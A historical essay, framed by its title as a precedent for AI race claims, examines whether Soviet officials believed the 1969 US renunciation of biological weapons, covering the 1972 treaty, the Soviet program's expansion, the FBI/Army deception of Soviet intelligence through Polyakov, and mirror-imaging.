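# Soviet Disbelief in the 1969 US Renunciation of Biological Weapons as a Precedent for AI Race Claims

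## Nixon's renunciation, the 1972 treaty and the Soviet expansion

Biological weapons use disease-causing organisms, or the poisons that organisms make, to kill or disable people, livestock or crops. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons program and destroy its stocks, whatever other states did. In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons but has no inspection system. Around the same time, the Soviet leadership secretly decided to build a far larger program of its own. The KGB, the state security service, told the scientists who joined this program that the American one was still running.

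The Soviet Union can be seen as having raced against a rival that had already dropped out. That would make the episode a warning for arguments about artificial intelligence, where governments and companies justify speed by pointing to competitors whose work they cannot inspect. How well this interpretation holds up depends a good deal on the order of events.

### What Nixon gave up and what he kept

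In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) renounced all lethal and incapacitating biological weapons. He confined future work to defensive research such as immunization and told the Defense Department to recommend how to dispose of existing stocks, and he made none of these decisions conditional on Soviet actions.

Nixon promised much less on chemical weapons. The United States would not use them first, and he would ask the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 agreement against using poison gas and germs in war. The country kept its chemical arsenal and the option of using it to retaliate against a chemical attack. Toxins fell between the two categories because living organisms usually make them but they act on the body as chemicals do. The November announcement did not settle their status, and the White House extended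 the ban to them only in February 1970.

Nixon renounced biological weapons for practical reasons. His administration had inherited a policy that nobody had reviewed in more than 15 years, according to the *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) in the Public Papers of the Presidents. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, ordered a review in May 1969. According to *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, the president's science advisers reported that biological weapons acted slowly, stored poorly and had unpredictable effects, which left them little use on the battlefield and limited value as a deterrent. The National Security Council reached a similar view that November after considerable disagreement, and chose to keep chemical weapons partly because it believed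 those had deterrent value (Bidgood and Revill, 2026).

The US Army had tested biological weapons extensively on land and at sea and believed, by its own calculations, that it had solved the problem of large-scale attack. But the weapons served no purpose that the much larger and more reliable nuclear arsenal did not already serve. Their spread was also a worry. As early as 1964, the CIA saw few obstacles to even many less developed countries acquiring some chemical or biological capability.

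Nixon also faced public pressure, most of it about chemicals. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, which the Soviet Union denounced. At home, open-air tests of nerve agent and the dumping of chemical munitions at sea had caused scandals, and some 5,000 people had signed a scientists' petition for a full policy review. Renouncing biological weapons answered some of this criticism while giving up little of military value. Bidgood and Revill add that Nixon wanted to look like a peacemaker but was privately dismissive of the treaty that followed.

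### Carrying out the promise

As far as Bidgood and Revill can tell, Washington gave Moscow no private notice of the announcement. It later tried to make the renunciation convincing. In July 1971 it began destroying the stocks and converting the facilities, with wide press coverage. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that American and foreign reporters watched the disposal, and that in August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team of four officials through former weapons facilities that were becoming cancer laboratories.

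Bidgood and Revill class these steps as demonstrative verification, meaning measures a state takes voluntarily, without a treaty, to show others that it has done what it announced. Such measures can establish that a particular building has changed its use. They are much weaker evidence that the work has not moved to another building, because the host chooses what visitors see. American conduct was also inconsistent. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a statement submitted to the US Congress, reports that until mid-1971 a US double agent was telling Soviet intelligence that a covert US program continued.

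There was also a real breach of Nixon's order, which covered the biological agents and toxins that the CIA had kept at Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons center in Maryland. In September 1975 the Church Committee (1975), a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, heard how the CIA had failed to destroy all of them. Investigators had found five grams of shellfish toxin and further material in a CIA laboratory.

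According to the testimony, the instructions were given orally and failed somewhere near the bottom of the chain of command. Richard Helms, the CIA's director at the time of the order, accepted that it applied to his agency and said he had agreed to end the program. His deputy, Thomas Karamessines, passed the instruction to the scientist Sidney Gottlieb, who later told him that it had been carried out. But a CIA scientist named Gordon testified that no superior had ever instructed him to destroy anything, and that he would have done so had he seen the president's order. The committee's chairman, Frank Church, summarized Gordon's evidence less favorably, saying that Gordon and his colleagues had trouble with the order and decided not to comply. Helms also did not recall mentioning the CIA's stock to the group that reviewed the policy in 1969.

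The case shows how hard compliance can be to judge, even from the inside. For five years the head of the agency wrongly believed that it had obeyed, and a foreign government had much less information than he did. But five grams in a laboratory is nothing like a military program, and the case does not suggest that the United States went on preparing for biological war.

### How the treaty lost its means of checking

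Diplomats had long negotiated over chemical and biological weapons together. Britain separated them on 10 July 1969, when it gave the disarmament conference in Geneva a draft treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union and its allies replied in September with a draft that covered both, arguing that a separate biological ban might speed up the chemical arms race. Nixon's announcement put the United States behind the British approach, which until then only Canada had supported. The U.S. State Department's history of the negotiations, published with the treaty's text, describes a deadlock that lasted through 1970.

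The Soviet delegation broke the deadlock on 30 March 1971 by introducing a draft limited to biological weapons and toxins. On 5 August the two superpowers submitted identical texts. The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in December by 110 votes to none. States began signing it on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

Bidgood and Revill conclude that the renunciation appears to have eased the Soviet move toward a separate ban, even though the Soviet military may not have believed it. The timing fits, and American diplomats were already reporting signs of a shift in August 1970. A White House memo written on the day of the Soviet move, *Shift in Soviet CBW Arms Control Position at Geneva*, suggests a more specific mechanism. In it, Guhin told Kissinger that Moscow apparently expected the United States to ratify the Geneva Protocol soon, and that the Soviet ambassador had earlier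 hinted at such a trade. Ratification was part of Nixon's November package, but it concerned the use of weapons in war, including chemical ones. So the package as a whole probably helped, and Soviet diplomats could respond to it without anyone in Moscow accepting that the American biological program had ended. Tension with China and the wish for better relations with Washington also pushed Moscow toward a separate ban.

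Leitenberg writes that the American and Soviet negotiators deleted on-site verification from the British draft. The British parliamentary record indicates that the draft provided for investigation after a complaint, rather than regular visits to laboratories by inspectors. According to Hansard (1969), the minister Fred Mulley told the House of Commons that, given the nature of the weapons, no inspection in advance could guarantee that they were not being made illicitly. In Hansard (1971), a member of Parliament asked the government to restore one provision for investigation, an automatic inquiry by the UN Secretary-General whenever a state complained of a biological attack. The minister Joseph Godber replied that the final text came directly from the Soviet redraft of March 1971.

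The treaty has no routine inspection because, as Mulley's remark shows, the British thought it could not work. It is harder to establish why the superpowers also cut the inquiry. Bidgood and Revill, drawing on the scholar Nicholas Sims, describe bilateral talks that hastily "gutted" the British text, seemingly because both sides saw the treaty mainly as a step toward the nuclear agreements they cared about more.

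Under the finished treaty, a state that suspects a violation can consult the other parties or complain to the UN Security Council, where both superpowers held a veto. In practice, verification rested on the parties policing themselves (Ward 2004). The central prohibition makes verification harder still, because it bans agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. A laboratory may grow a dangerous organism for vaccine work but not for weapons, so an observer has to judge purpose as well as equipment. France abstained in the General Assembly partly because it thought the controls inadequate.

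### The Soviet program

By 1969 the Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons for four decades. A secret 1928 decree set up its first program, some 15 years before the United States had one. The Soviet program grew after 1945, helped by what Soviet officers learned from captured Japanese specialists and from American publications.

By the late 1960s the Soviet biological weapons program had stalled. Zilinskas blames the dominance of nuclear weapons in military planning and the damage done to Soviet genetics by the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who had persuaded Stalin to suppress the field's basic theories. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in the program, recalled that the military command had considered closing it. But according to the former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff, whom Zilinskas quotes, the Soviet leadership issued a secret decree in August 1967 calling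 for preparations to match what it took to be a successful American chemical and biological effort. Garthoff found only an archive index entry that refers to the decree, so its contents are uncertain. If he is right about them, the leadership was already thinking about catching up with the American program two years before Nixon renounced it.

Nobody outside the Russian archives can say exactly when the Soviet Union decided to expand its biological weapons program, the decision that matters most here. Zilinskas places it sometime in 1969–1971. Leitenberg gives a more definite date, saying that the party's Central Committee, under Leonid Brezhnev, approved a massive expansion at the very end of 1971. The two men wrote the standard history of the program together, largely from interviews with former weapons scientists who had no access to top-level decisions, so their agreement on the broad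 period is not independent confirmation. If Leitenberg is right, approval came about two years after the renunciation and a few months after Soviet diplomats had agreed on the text of a treaty against such weapons. If the decision came as early as Zilinskas allows, the planning could have begun before Nixon's announcement.

They approved the second-generation program, which added genetic engineering to the older methods and ran until about 1992. The General Staff, the Soviet military's central planning body, directed it through a new department. Much of the research and production went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that used the ordinary biotechnology industry as cover.

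Accounts differ on when Biopreparat began. Zilinskas cites a top-secret edict of 1971 that ordered its creation. He also quotes a later director of one of the institutes involved, who traced the work to a joint party and government decree of 1973. Other histories give April 1974. These dates may mark stages of one process, from order to funding to working organization. On any of them, the Soviet leadership created Biopreparat after Nixon's 1969 renunciation, and the program it expanded was an older military one. The common short account, in which the Soviet Union responded to Nixon by expanding Biopreparat, is therefore wrong.

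Zilinskas judged the resulting Soviet program to be by far the largest and most sophisticated biological weapons program in the world. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a large test site. That figure covers the whole program, including facilities under the ministries of defense, agriculture and health, though people sometimes mistakenly apply it to Biopreparat alone. At least seven or eight of the plants stood in reserve, ready to begin production on the scale of thousands of tons within a year if war with the United States seemed near. The whole program was illegal from 1975, when the BWC took effect.

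The size of the Soviet program stayed hidden even after 1979, when an accident at a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores over part of the city and six villages beyond it. It came out only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the program's main research institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Zilinskas dates the defection to March and Leitenberg to late October. In March 1990 the American and British governments jointly asked Moscow to shut the program down, and over the next year or so their leaders and officials raised it as many as fifteen times. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the program existed, though he knew of it according to Politburo papers that Leitenberg cites.

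Under American pressure, Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons program had existed and promised to end it. That September, Russia agreed to let American and British visitors into its military biological facilities, but the talks on access collapsed in 1996, and the three main military laboratories were still closed when Zilinskas wrote in 2016. Zilinskas reports that since Vladimir Putin came to power at the end of 1999, Russia's official position has contradicted Yeltsin's admission, holding that the Soviet Union did only defensive research.

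## What Soviet officials believed about the American program, and how it is known

Most of the evidence about Soviet beliefs comes from people who had no part in the decision to expand the program. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen former weapons scientists and dozens of other people for their 2012 history, according to the Federation of American Scientists' review, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The scientists came mainly from Biopreparat, and Zilinskas explains that they learned what they knew of military thinking from officers they worked with, sometimes in relaxed moments. The documents that record the decision are still secret, and Russia has made it a crime to reveal anything about the old offensive program.

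In 2006 researchers obtained a set of Central Committee documents, but the earliest dates from 1986, about fifteen years after the decision. They are good evidence about Gorbachev's government but not about Brezhnev's.

Even a perfect record of what Soviet officials said would not show what they believed. A general who said that the American program continued might have reached that conclusion from the evidence, or he might have been repeating a false report that someone had fed him. He might also have known that the program was over and used the claim as a pretext. More than one of these explanations could apply to a single briefing, if the speaker knew the claim was false and the audience believed it.

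The possibility of pretext deserves some weight because Moscow had falsely accused the United States of using biological weapons since 1949, most famously during the Korean War. In lecture slides published by CISSM, a security studies center at the University of Maryland, Leitenberg points out that internal Central Committee papers from the spring of 1953 describe the Korean charges as fraudulent. Soviet leaders had therefore at least once spread a story about American germ warfare that they knew was false. Their statements on the subject are weak evidence of what they believed, though the later story was not necessarily a knowing lie.

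### The scientists

Every former scientist from the secret laboratories whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended KGB briefings on the American threat. The briefers said that the United States was doing offensive research and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. They never presented evidence, according to Leitenberg's CISSM slides. Some listeners thought the briefings were slanted and appealed crudely to patriotism.

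Scientists at the Defense Ministry's institutes knew about the BWC, and their superiors told them that the Americans were violating it and that their job was to defend the motherland. Biopreparat's scientists, by contrast, say that nobody told them about the treaty. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported in 1975 that the treaty had taken effect but did not print its first two articles, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing stocks.

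For *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025), Smithson interviewed more than 100 Soviet weapons scientists and visited 16 of the facilities. She describes four levels of access. New recruits believed that they were doing ordinary research on viruses or bacteria, though the guards and the ban on talking to neighboring laboratories made many of them suspicious. At the second level, officials told scientists about a secret weapons program but said that its research was only for defense against an aggressive American program. One scientist vomited within minutes of hearing this. Scientists learned that the work was offensive only at the third level, which few people reached. By Leitenberg's count, about 30 of the 4,200 employees at Vector, the program's main virus institute, held the clearance for offensive work.

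At the second level, scientists heard about the American program in the same briefing as the claim that Soviet work was defensive. Whoever designed the briefing knew that the claim about Soviet work was false. They may have been equally cynical about the American program, or they may have believed what they said about it. The interviews cannot show whether the KGB was sincere on this point, because the interviewees had only received the briefing.

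These recollections are better evidence about what the listeners believed, though still imperfect. A scientist who thought the KGB was lying could not safely say so, and many who privately objected to the work felt unable to quit, so their silence at the time did not mean that they agreed. Decades later, a former weapons scientist also has a reason to remember believing in the American program, because that belief helps excuse his part in the Soviet one. Reports of scepticism are more persuasive because they do less to excuse the speaker.

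Two members of the program wrote memoirs. One was Igor Domaradskij, who headed Biopreparat's research council and published *Biowarrior* with Wendy Orent in 2003. He dismissed the idea that his colleagues didn't know what their work was for, remarking that only someone with milk still wet on his lips could have failed to understand. His account undercuts the cover story that the work was defensive. It leaves open whether his colleagues believed in an American program, since a scientist could know he was making weapons and still think the Americans were making them too.

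The better-known memoir is *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman 1999), by Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992. It made the program widely known, and many later accounts depend on it. Leitenberg thinks Alibek is right about some things and wrong about others, so each claim needs separate checking. His main example is the report that the Soviet Union had a biological warhead for its SS-18 intercontinental missile. Leitenberg concluded that work on such a warhead started in the 1970s, stalled and was never finished. He adds that Alibek did not mention the weapon when Western officials debriefed him. If Alibek could be wrong about a weapon from his own years in the program, his account of what Brezhnev's generals thought before he joined is also doubtful.

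Alibek's account is more useful on the gap between what officials said and what they knew. In 1990 he took the Soviet reply to the British and American protest to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. Biopreparat had written it with the Military-Industrial Commission, the body that oversaw Soviet weapons programs. Karpov told Alibek that he knew who he was and what he did, and knew that nothing in the reply was true. The exchange concerned the Soviet program, not the American one, but it shows that a senior official could receive a formal statement about biological weapons knowing it was false, and that the people who drafted such statements expected him to pass them on.

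The evidence best supports the view that the scientists believed the American program continued because others told them so, though an unknown number had doubts. None of the scientists in these accounts reported independent grounds for the belief.

### The generals and politicians

The military planners had access to more secrets than the scientists did, but much of what they read came from the same sources. Their open sources were the Soviet news agency, the party and government newspapers, and technical journals from state presses. Their classified reports came from the KGB and from the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. Zilinskas writes that the GRU often gave the General Staff vastly exaggerated figures on American military strength. The General Staff passed these figures on to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, and so won funding for the weapons that it and its allies in industry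 wanted. A general or politician who doubted such a report would have had no other evidence to check it against.

This is a plausible account of how top Soviet officials could have come to believe in the American program, but it is not direct evidence that they did. Zilinskas is reasoning from how the system usually worked. His evidence of exaggeration concerns American military power in general, and he cites no GRU report on biological weapons from 1969–1971.

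One version of the belief was also very hard to refute. As Zilinskas describes it, the Americans had closed or converted their government laboratories and then moved the forbidden work to universities and private companies. Destroying stocks in front of reporters could not disprove this, since anyone who held the theory already accepted that the old facilities were no longer in use for weapons work. The theory also had some basis in fact. A US Army report to Congress in 1977 listed 288 contracts with 73 educational institutions and 440 contracts with 181 industrial firms under the program that Nixon ended. A Soviet analyst who knew about these contractors could reasonably have wondered what they were doing after 1969, but he would still have needed evidence that any of them had continued the work.

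Sergei Rogov, who directed the Russian Academy of Sciences' institute for the study of the United States and Canada, told Western interviewers that the Soviet military "would not have believed the US assurances" whatever Washington did to prove them. Bidgood and Revill repeat the statement from the 2012 history. It is the most direct testimony about the generals, and it fits the theory of hidden contractors. But Rogov was a civilian scholar describing soldiers long after the event. He was also answering a hypothetical question, since the United States never offered the Soviet military anything close to full proof. His answer makes the generals sound more united than they were. Some of them had wanted to give up biological weapons in the late 1960s, and Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case, which could have happened only if some officers took the decision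 more or less at face value.

The only recorded Soviet reaction to an actual American demonstration came from the health minister, Petrovsky, who complained about the "superficiality" of the visit at a press conference after his August 1972 tour. Nicholas Wade, who covered the visit for the journal *Science*, wrote that conversion to cancer research had hardly begun and that the Soviet party saw the building much as the Army had left it. Wade guessed that the visitors might still suspect secret weapons work.

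The suspicion is Wade's guess, and Petrovsky's recorded complaint is narrower, although people sometimes read the episode as proof of Soviet disbelief. The complaint was fair, since he could learn little about the rest of the country from a short tour of a building that was being converted. It also suited his government, which had just approved a secret program of its own and did not want to certify that the Americans had stopped. Petrovsky's ministry was part of that program, and one of his deputies, Pyotr Burgasov, had once worked on biological weapons, but it is unclear how much Petrovsky knew. On any of the dates historians give for the decision to expand the program, the visit came too late to affect it.

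The evidence about the politicians is better for 1990, because Central Committee papers from that year are available. After the British and American protest that year, Lev Zaikov, the party secretary for the defense industry, sent Gorbachev a three-page memorandum on the Soviet program. Leitenberg reports in the CISSM slides that Zaikov mixed real information with some disinformation and added that the United States was doing the same thing. In his denials to the Americans, Gorbachev added that he had heard they had such weapons themselves. So twenty years after the renunciation, the officials responsible for the program were still making this claim to the head of the government. It is unclear whether Gorbachev believed it, because he had just faced an accusation he knew to be true and a counter-accusation was convenient.

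Some Soviet leaders may have believed Nixon all along. Leitenberg lists as one possible reason for the Soviet expansion that, with the American program ended, the Soviet Union could gain an advantage nobody else had. He labels this explanation "pure cynical deception" and cites Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, on the attitudes of the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and the Defense Ministry. If this explanation is right, the leaders expanded their program because they believed the Americans had stopped, and any talk of a continuing American program was a pretext.

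The evidence does not settle whether Soviet officials believed the American program had continued. Ordinary planners, and politicians who depended on intelligence summaries, seem most likely to have believed it because others told them so. For the people who ran the Soviet program and gained from its growth, the claim is at least as likely to have been a pretext. The explanation with the least support is that the leadership as a whole examined American conduct carefully and sincerely concluded that Nixon was lying, since no document or witness describes such an assessment.

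### The heads of the KGB and GRU

Zilinskas has no doubt that the top intelligence officials knew the United States had given up its offensive program, because, he argues, they could see raw reports before anyone filtered them. They did not necessarily tell the people below them. If he is right, the KGB briefings were a pretext for officials at the top, and only people lower down sincerely believed them.

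The visible evidence supports him. Leitenberg and Zilinskas are certain that Soviet diplomats and intelligence officers followed the press coverage of the destruction of the stocks. Leitenberg also writes that Soviet intelligence apparently never found an offensive program anywhere in the United States between 1971 and 1992. An intelligence chief who had searched for two decades without finding a site had good reason to think there was none, though he could also have concluded that the Americans were hiding their program well, as the Soviets were hiding theirs.

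But Zilinskas is inferring what the KGB and GRU chiefs must have concluded from their files, and no head of either agency has confirmed it. His inference also assumes that the raw reports were accurate, and at least some from the crucial period were not, because the United States was feeding the GRU false information.

### The American deception

From about 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran an operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological weapons. It grew out of a wider effort against the GRU. Joseph Cassidy, an Army sergeant, had been posing as a traitor since 1959. The Americans used him to pass along thousands of documents about a nerve agent they thought could not be made into a weapon, hoping Soviet chemists would waste years on it. Leitenberg dates this chemical deception to 1964 and says some of the documents concerned a biological toxin.

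The biological part of the deception operation began with the US military's Pacific tests in the 1960s. Moscow knew about the tests, and the operation was meant to mislead it about which organisms the Americans had chosen. The main channel was Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer and later a general, who was secretly working for the Americans. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, brought his role to public attention.

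Until November 1969, the deception had been about a real program. After Nixon announced that the program was over, the US officials running the deception began also to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive work. They passed this claim to the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, through a man the GRU regarded as one of its own officers. Spy services often trust secret reports like this more than public statements.

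The White House apparently did not know about the operation. Henry Kissinger chaired the interagency committee that was supposed to oversee covert operations, but some FBI operations fell outside its control. According to Leitenberg, the operation came to light by chance when the FBI described it to a group at the State Department. One person there saw the danger and alerted the National Security Council, and the CIA heard about it only then. Leitenberg's two accounts differ slightly on the date. In one, the council and the CIA learned of the operation in early 1971, and in the other, the FBI briefing took place in the middle of the year. In both, the false messages stopped by mid-1971, before any country had signed the BWC.

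This leaves a window of about twenty months, from late 1969 to mid-1971, almost all of it within the period in which Zilinskas places the Soviet decision. Leitenberg dates the approval to the very end of 1971, a few months after the messages stopped. Accounts that draw on Garthoff instead link the messages to an increase in Soviet work in January 1973, and Zilinskas does cite a Defense Ministry decree from that month on the new directorate that ran the program. The messages had stopped about a year and a half earlier, but they could still have influenced Soviet decisions because nobody had told the GRU that the reports were false.

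Telling the GRU the truth would have been very difficult. If Polyakov had reported that the secret program did not exist, the GRU would have asked why he had been wrong, and the answer might have exposed him. An official American admission would have revealed the whole deception and probably his part in it. Moscow would also have had to believe a government that was admitting it had lied about the same thing. But if the Americans just stopped sending messages, the old ones would stay in the GRU's files as good intelligence. Leitenberg raises these questions in the CISSM slides but does not know what the Americans decided or whether they sent a final message.

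US officials then seem to have forgotten about the operation. After Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989, something he said about Soviet views of the American program led officials to rediscover the operation, and the CIA studied what the Soviets had thought after 1969.

The deception weakens Zilinskas's argument about the intelligence chiefs, because Polyakov's reports were the kind of raw material from which Zilinskas expects them to have learned the truth. A GRU chief reading his files in 1970 would have found a trusted officer's secret information contradicting press reports of American disarmament, and he could have sincerely believed the officer. The argument holds up better for the KGB, a separate service that may not have seen Polyakov's reports, and for later years, as the search for American sites kept failing.

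It is unknown whether the lies changed Soviet policy. According to CISSM's slides, none of the available Politburo papers mentions them, and neither does any version of the Central Committee's decision or of the 1971 memorandum in which leading scientists urged the use of genetic engineering for weapons. None of the people interviewed had heard of them. This is limited evidence that the lies had no effect, because the papers start in 1986, the memorandum and the decision are known only from second-hand descriptions, and the interviewees did not have the clearance to see agent reports. The GRU would also have kept its source's information out of wide circulation if it wanted to protect him, which could explain why the KGB's briefers offered no proof.

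Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the operation "a horrendous mistake by the United States", but according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their view, it may have reinforced a belief that the Soviets already held. They go a little further on the Soviet anthrax program, writing that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of that work. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quoted this sentence but made a stronger claim itself, that at minimum Soviet officials appeared to have increased anthrax production because they falsely believed the Americans were doing so. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's more cautious wording is better justified, since no known Soviet document or witness connects Polyakov's reports to a decision about anthrax or any other weapon.

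## Mirror-imaging and other explanations for the Soviet expansion

False reports from a trusted agent may have persuaded some Soviet officials that the American program continued. Some may also have wrongly assumed that the United States worked as their own country did. Intelligence analysts call this mistake mirror-imaging, which the encyclopedia article *Cognitive traps for intelligence analysis* defines as an analyst's assumption that the people he studies think like him.

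The article traces the systematic study of such errors to Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of pieces written for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. Heuer explains that when hard information is scarce, analysts rely on their beliefs about how things normally happen in the country concerned. An analyst who knows little about that country may assume that things happen there as they do in his own.

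The political scientist Robert Jervis had described the same tendency in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), which argues that a leader's experience of his own political system affects what he notices in others. Jervis cites George Kennan's view that Allied statesmen could not picture the passions of the Russian civil war because their own societies kept such violence out of sight. He also warns against calling every such misreading irrational, because nobody can interpret facts without some prior theory, and a government that dropped its theory after every report that contradicted it would learn nothing.

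Worst-case planning and deliberate threat inflation can both look like mirror-imaging from outside. A general planning for the worst may think the rival has probably stopped but still prepare in case it hasn't, because he fears being caught unready more than he minds wasting money. Jervis notes that officials often see this as playing it safe, and that it can be reasonable if being caught unready would be much worse than overspending. In threat inflation, the speaker exaggerates the danger to win money or support, whatever he privately believes.

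In a security dilemma, the fear is a response to something the other side is really doing. One state arms to protect itself, and its rivals take this as preparation for attack and arm in turn. American defensive research, which Nixon kept, could have had this effect. But Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, find little evidence that the security dilemma explains past biological programs. Even where a country was reacting to an enemy, they doubt that its main aim was to match the enemy's weapons.

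These explanations imply different remedies. Better knowledge of American institutions might have corrected mirror-imaging, and thorough inspections might have reassured a worst-case planner, but neither would have stopped an official who was exaggerating on purpose.

### Reading American journals with Soviet eyes

Zilinskas gives one example of mirror-imaging. In November 1970, *Military Review*, a journal of the US Army's staff college, ran a lead article called "Ethnic Weapons", which speculated about weapons that would harm some populations more than others. He suggests that Soviet officers took the article as a sign of official US policy, because a similar article in a Soviet journal would almost always have had official approval.

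The claim about Soviet publishing is well supported. Smithson describes a censorship office that reviewed all print, radio and television before release and had staff inside the Defense Ministry, the KGB and the Academy of Sciences. The claim about Soviet readers has much less support. Zilinskas cites a personal communication from Mikhail Tsypkin, an American specialist on Soviet military affairs, but no Soviet officer who read the article. If the leadership decided on the expansion in 1969 or early 1970, the article also came too late to influence that decision. And because the US Army published the journal, a reader could have suspected that the Army was interested without confusing the two political systems.

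His other example is weaker. In 1977 two retired Soviet generals wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States had long been working on "genetic weapons", citing Pentagon budget documents from 1963 and 1970. Their article appeared years after the Soviet decision. The documents were also real, so if the generals were wrong, they had misread evidence about the Pentagon rather than projected Soviet habits onto it.

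An older case shows more directly that American publications could influence Soviet policy. Theodor Rosebury had run a laboratory in the wartime American program. He published a long article on germ warfare in 1947, followed in 1949 by a book on how to avoid it. Some of the former Soviet scientists whom Zilinskas and his co-author interviewed called these works the main reason their government strengthened its program in the 1950s. But in this case the Soviet readers were right about American activity, because the United States did have an offensive program.

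A broader version of the argument is that Soviet officials expected the Americans to cheat because they would have cheated themselves. The secret program they imagined, hidden in universities and private companies, resembles the one they built behind a civilian industry. The Soviet government had involved civilian bodies as early as 1928, when it gave its health commissariat a share of the military's biological work. But the Americans had used hundreds of outside contractors, and a US double agent was reporting that the work continued. An official could have reached the same conclusion from this evidence without projecting. No known witness describes a Soviet official reasoning that the Americans must be cheating because Moscow would.

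The Americans may also have been mirror-imaging. According to Smithson, the CIA judged in 1969 that the Soviet military was sceptical of biological weapons because their effects were delayed and unpredictable, which were also reasons Nixon's advisers gave for abandoning them. She calls the assessment far off the mark, but her account of Soviet war plans draws heavily on the defector Ken Alibek, who is not always reliable. The CIA was at least partly right about 1969, since some Soviet commanders did want to drop the program, but it failed to foresee that the sceptics would lose.

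### Why visible disarmament may not persuade

Jervis points out that people often treat evidence as support for their theory when it fits a rival theory just as well. Before Germany invaded Norway in 1940, the British and Norwegians detected German ships heading that way. They expected the ships to try to break out into the Atlantic, and the course seemed to confirm this, but an invasion fleet would have taken the same course.

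The conversion of American weapons laboratories was similarly ambiguous. It should have changed even a careful observer's mind only a little, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a Soviet analyst is 90 percent sure that the American program continues in secret. He thinks that he would see the old sites openly converted with probability 0.95 if the program had ended. If it had moved elsewhere, he puts the probability at 0.80, because a government hiding a program has good reason to stage the same display. He then sees the conversion. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives his new belief that the program continues:

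(0.90 × 0.80) / (0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.72 / 0.815 ≈ 0.88

So he is still about 88 percent sure. He handled the evidence correctly, but it was almost as likely under one theory as under the other.

Suppose that, instead of watching a conversion, he can send inspectors wherever he likes. A hidden program would pass their inspection only 10 percent of the time, while a country that had really stopped would pass 95 percent of the time. If he again starts out 90 percent sure that there is a hidden program, a clean inspection lowers that to about 49 percent. A second would lower it to about 9 percent, provided that whatever might have fooled the first team would not also fool the second.

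Mirror-imaging could affect this calculation by shaping the analyst's guess about how easily the Americans could keep a secret. Smithson writes that Soviet weapons scientists with moral objections had no reporter or legislator to turn to. American scientists did, and in 1975 a Senate committee exposed the CIA's few grams of forbidden toxin in public hearings. By the 1980s, nothing comparable had been revealed about a large military program, which was decent evidence that there wasn't one. An analyst who assumed that American secrets were as safe as Soviet ones would have given this evidence little weight. In 1971, when the Soviet decision was either recent or still to come, hardly any of it existed.

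### The biologist and the general

Disbelief was also useful to people who wanted the program for other reasons. Zilinskas names two men as its chief promoters.

Yuri Ovchinnikov was a chemist who became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties, and soon afterward one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo. Soviet biology was still recovering from Lysenko, and Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov feared it would never catch up with the West. A military program was the quickest way to get money. According to the defector Vladimir Pasechnik, Ovchinnikov sent the Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971 arguing that national defense required the new biotechnology. He reportedly modeled it on a physicist's prewar appeal to Stalin for nuclear weapons. Pasechnik had not read the memorandum but had heard about it from friends in the Academy.

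Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas acknowledges that the quote may be apocryphal. His interviews with former weapons scientists are better evidence. Nearly all of them considered Ovchinnikov the program's most influential advocate, and several said that he had no personal interest in weapons research and used it to gain political power and fund scientists he favored. In 1985, Ovchinnikov told the American geneticist Joshua Lederberg that he had won Brezhnev's personal backing to modernize Soviet biology for medicine and agriculture. He would hardly have mentioned weapons to an American, but the remark fits the view that he cared mainly about the science.

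Smithson also credits Ovchinnikov with reversing the military's loss of interest. His case relied on an American threat, but not the one in the KGB's briefings. In Zilinskas's reconstruction, he warned that the Pentagon was likely to use genetic engineering to make new weapons. This was a forecast, since Paul Berg's laboratory in California did not publish the first experiments joining DNA from different sources until 1972, after Ovchinnikov had reportedly written his memorandum. His prediction did not depend on whether the Americans had completely ended their old program, although people who trusted Nixon would have been harder to persuade.

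The other promoter was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military's biological program from the 1950s until 1985. Igor Domaradskij, who worked in the system Smirnov built, called him "our apologist for biological warfare". Some of Smirnov's colleagues wanted to close the program, and Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case. Zilinskas believes that Smirnov, helped by exaggerated GRU reports, replied that the Americans were lying and had only moved the work elsewhere.

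No document or witness confirms that Smirnov argued this way, but it is a reasonable inference from his position. The accusation would have turned the best argument for closing his program into an argument for expanding it, so he had a motive to make it whether or not he believed it.

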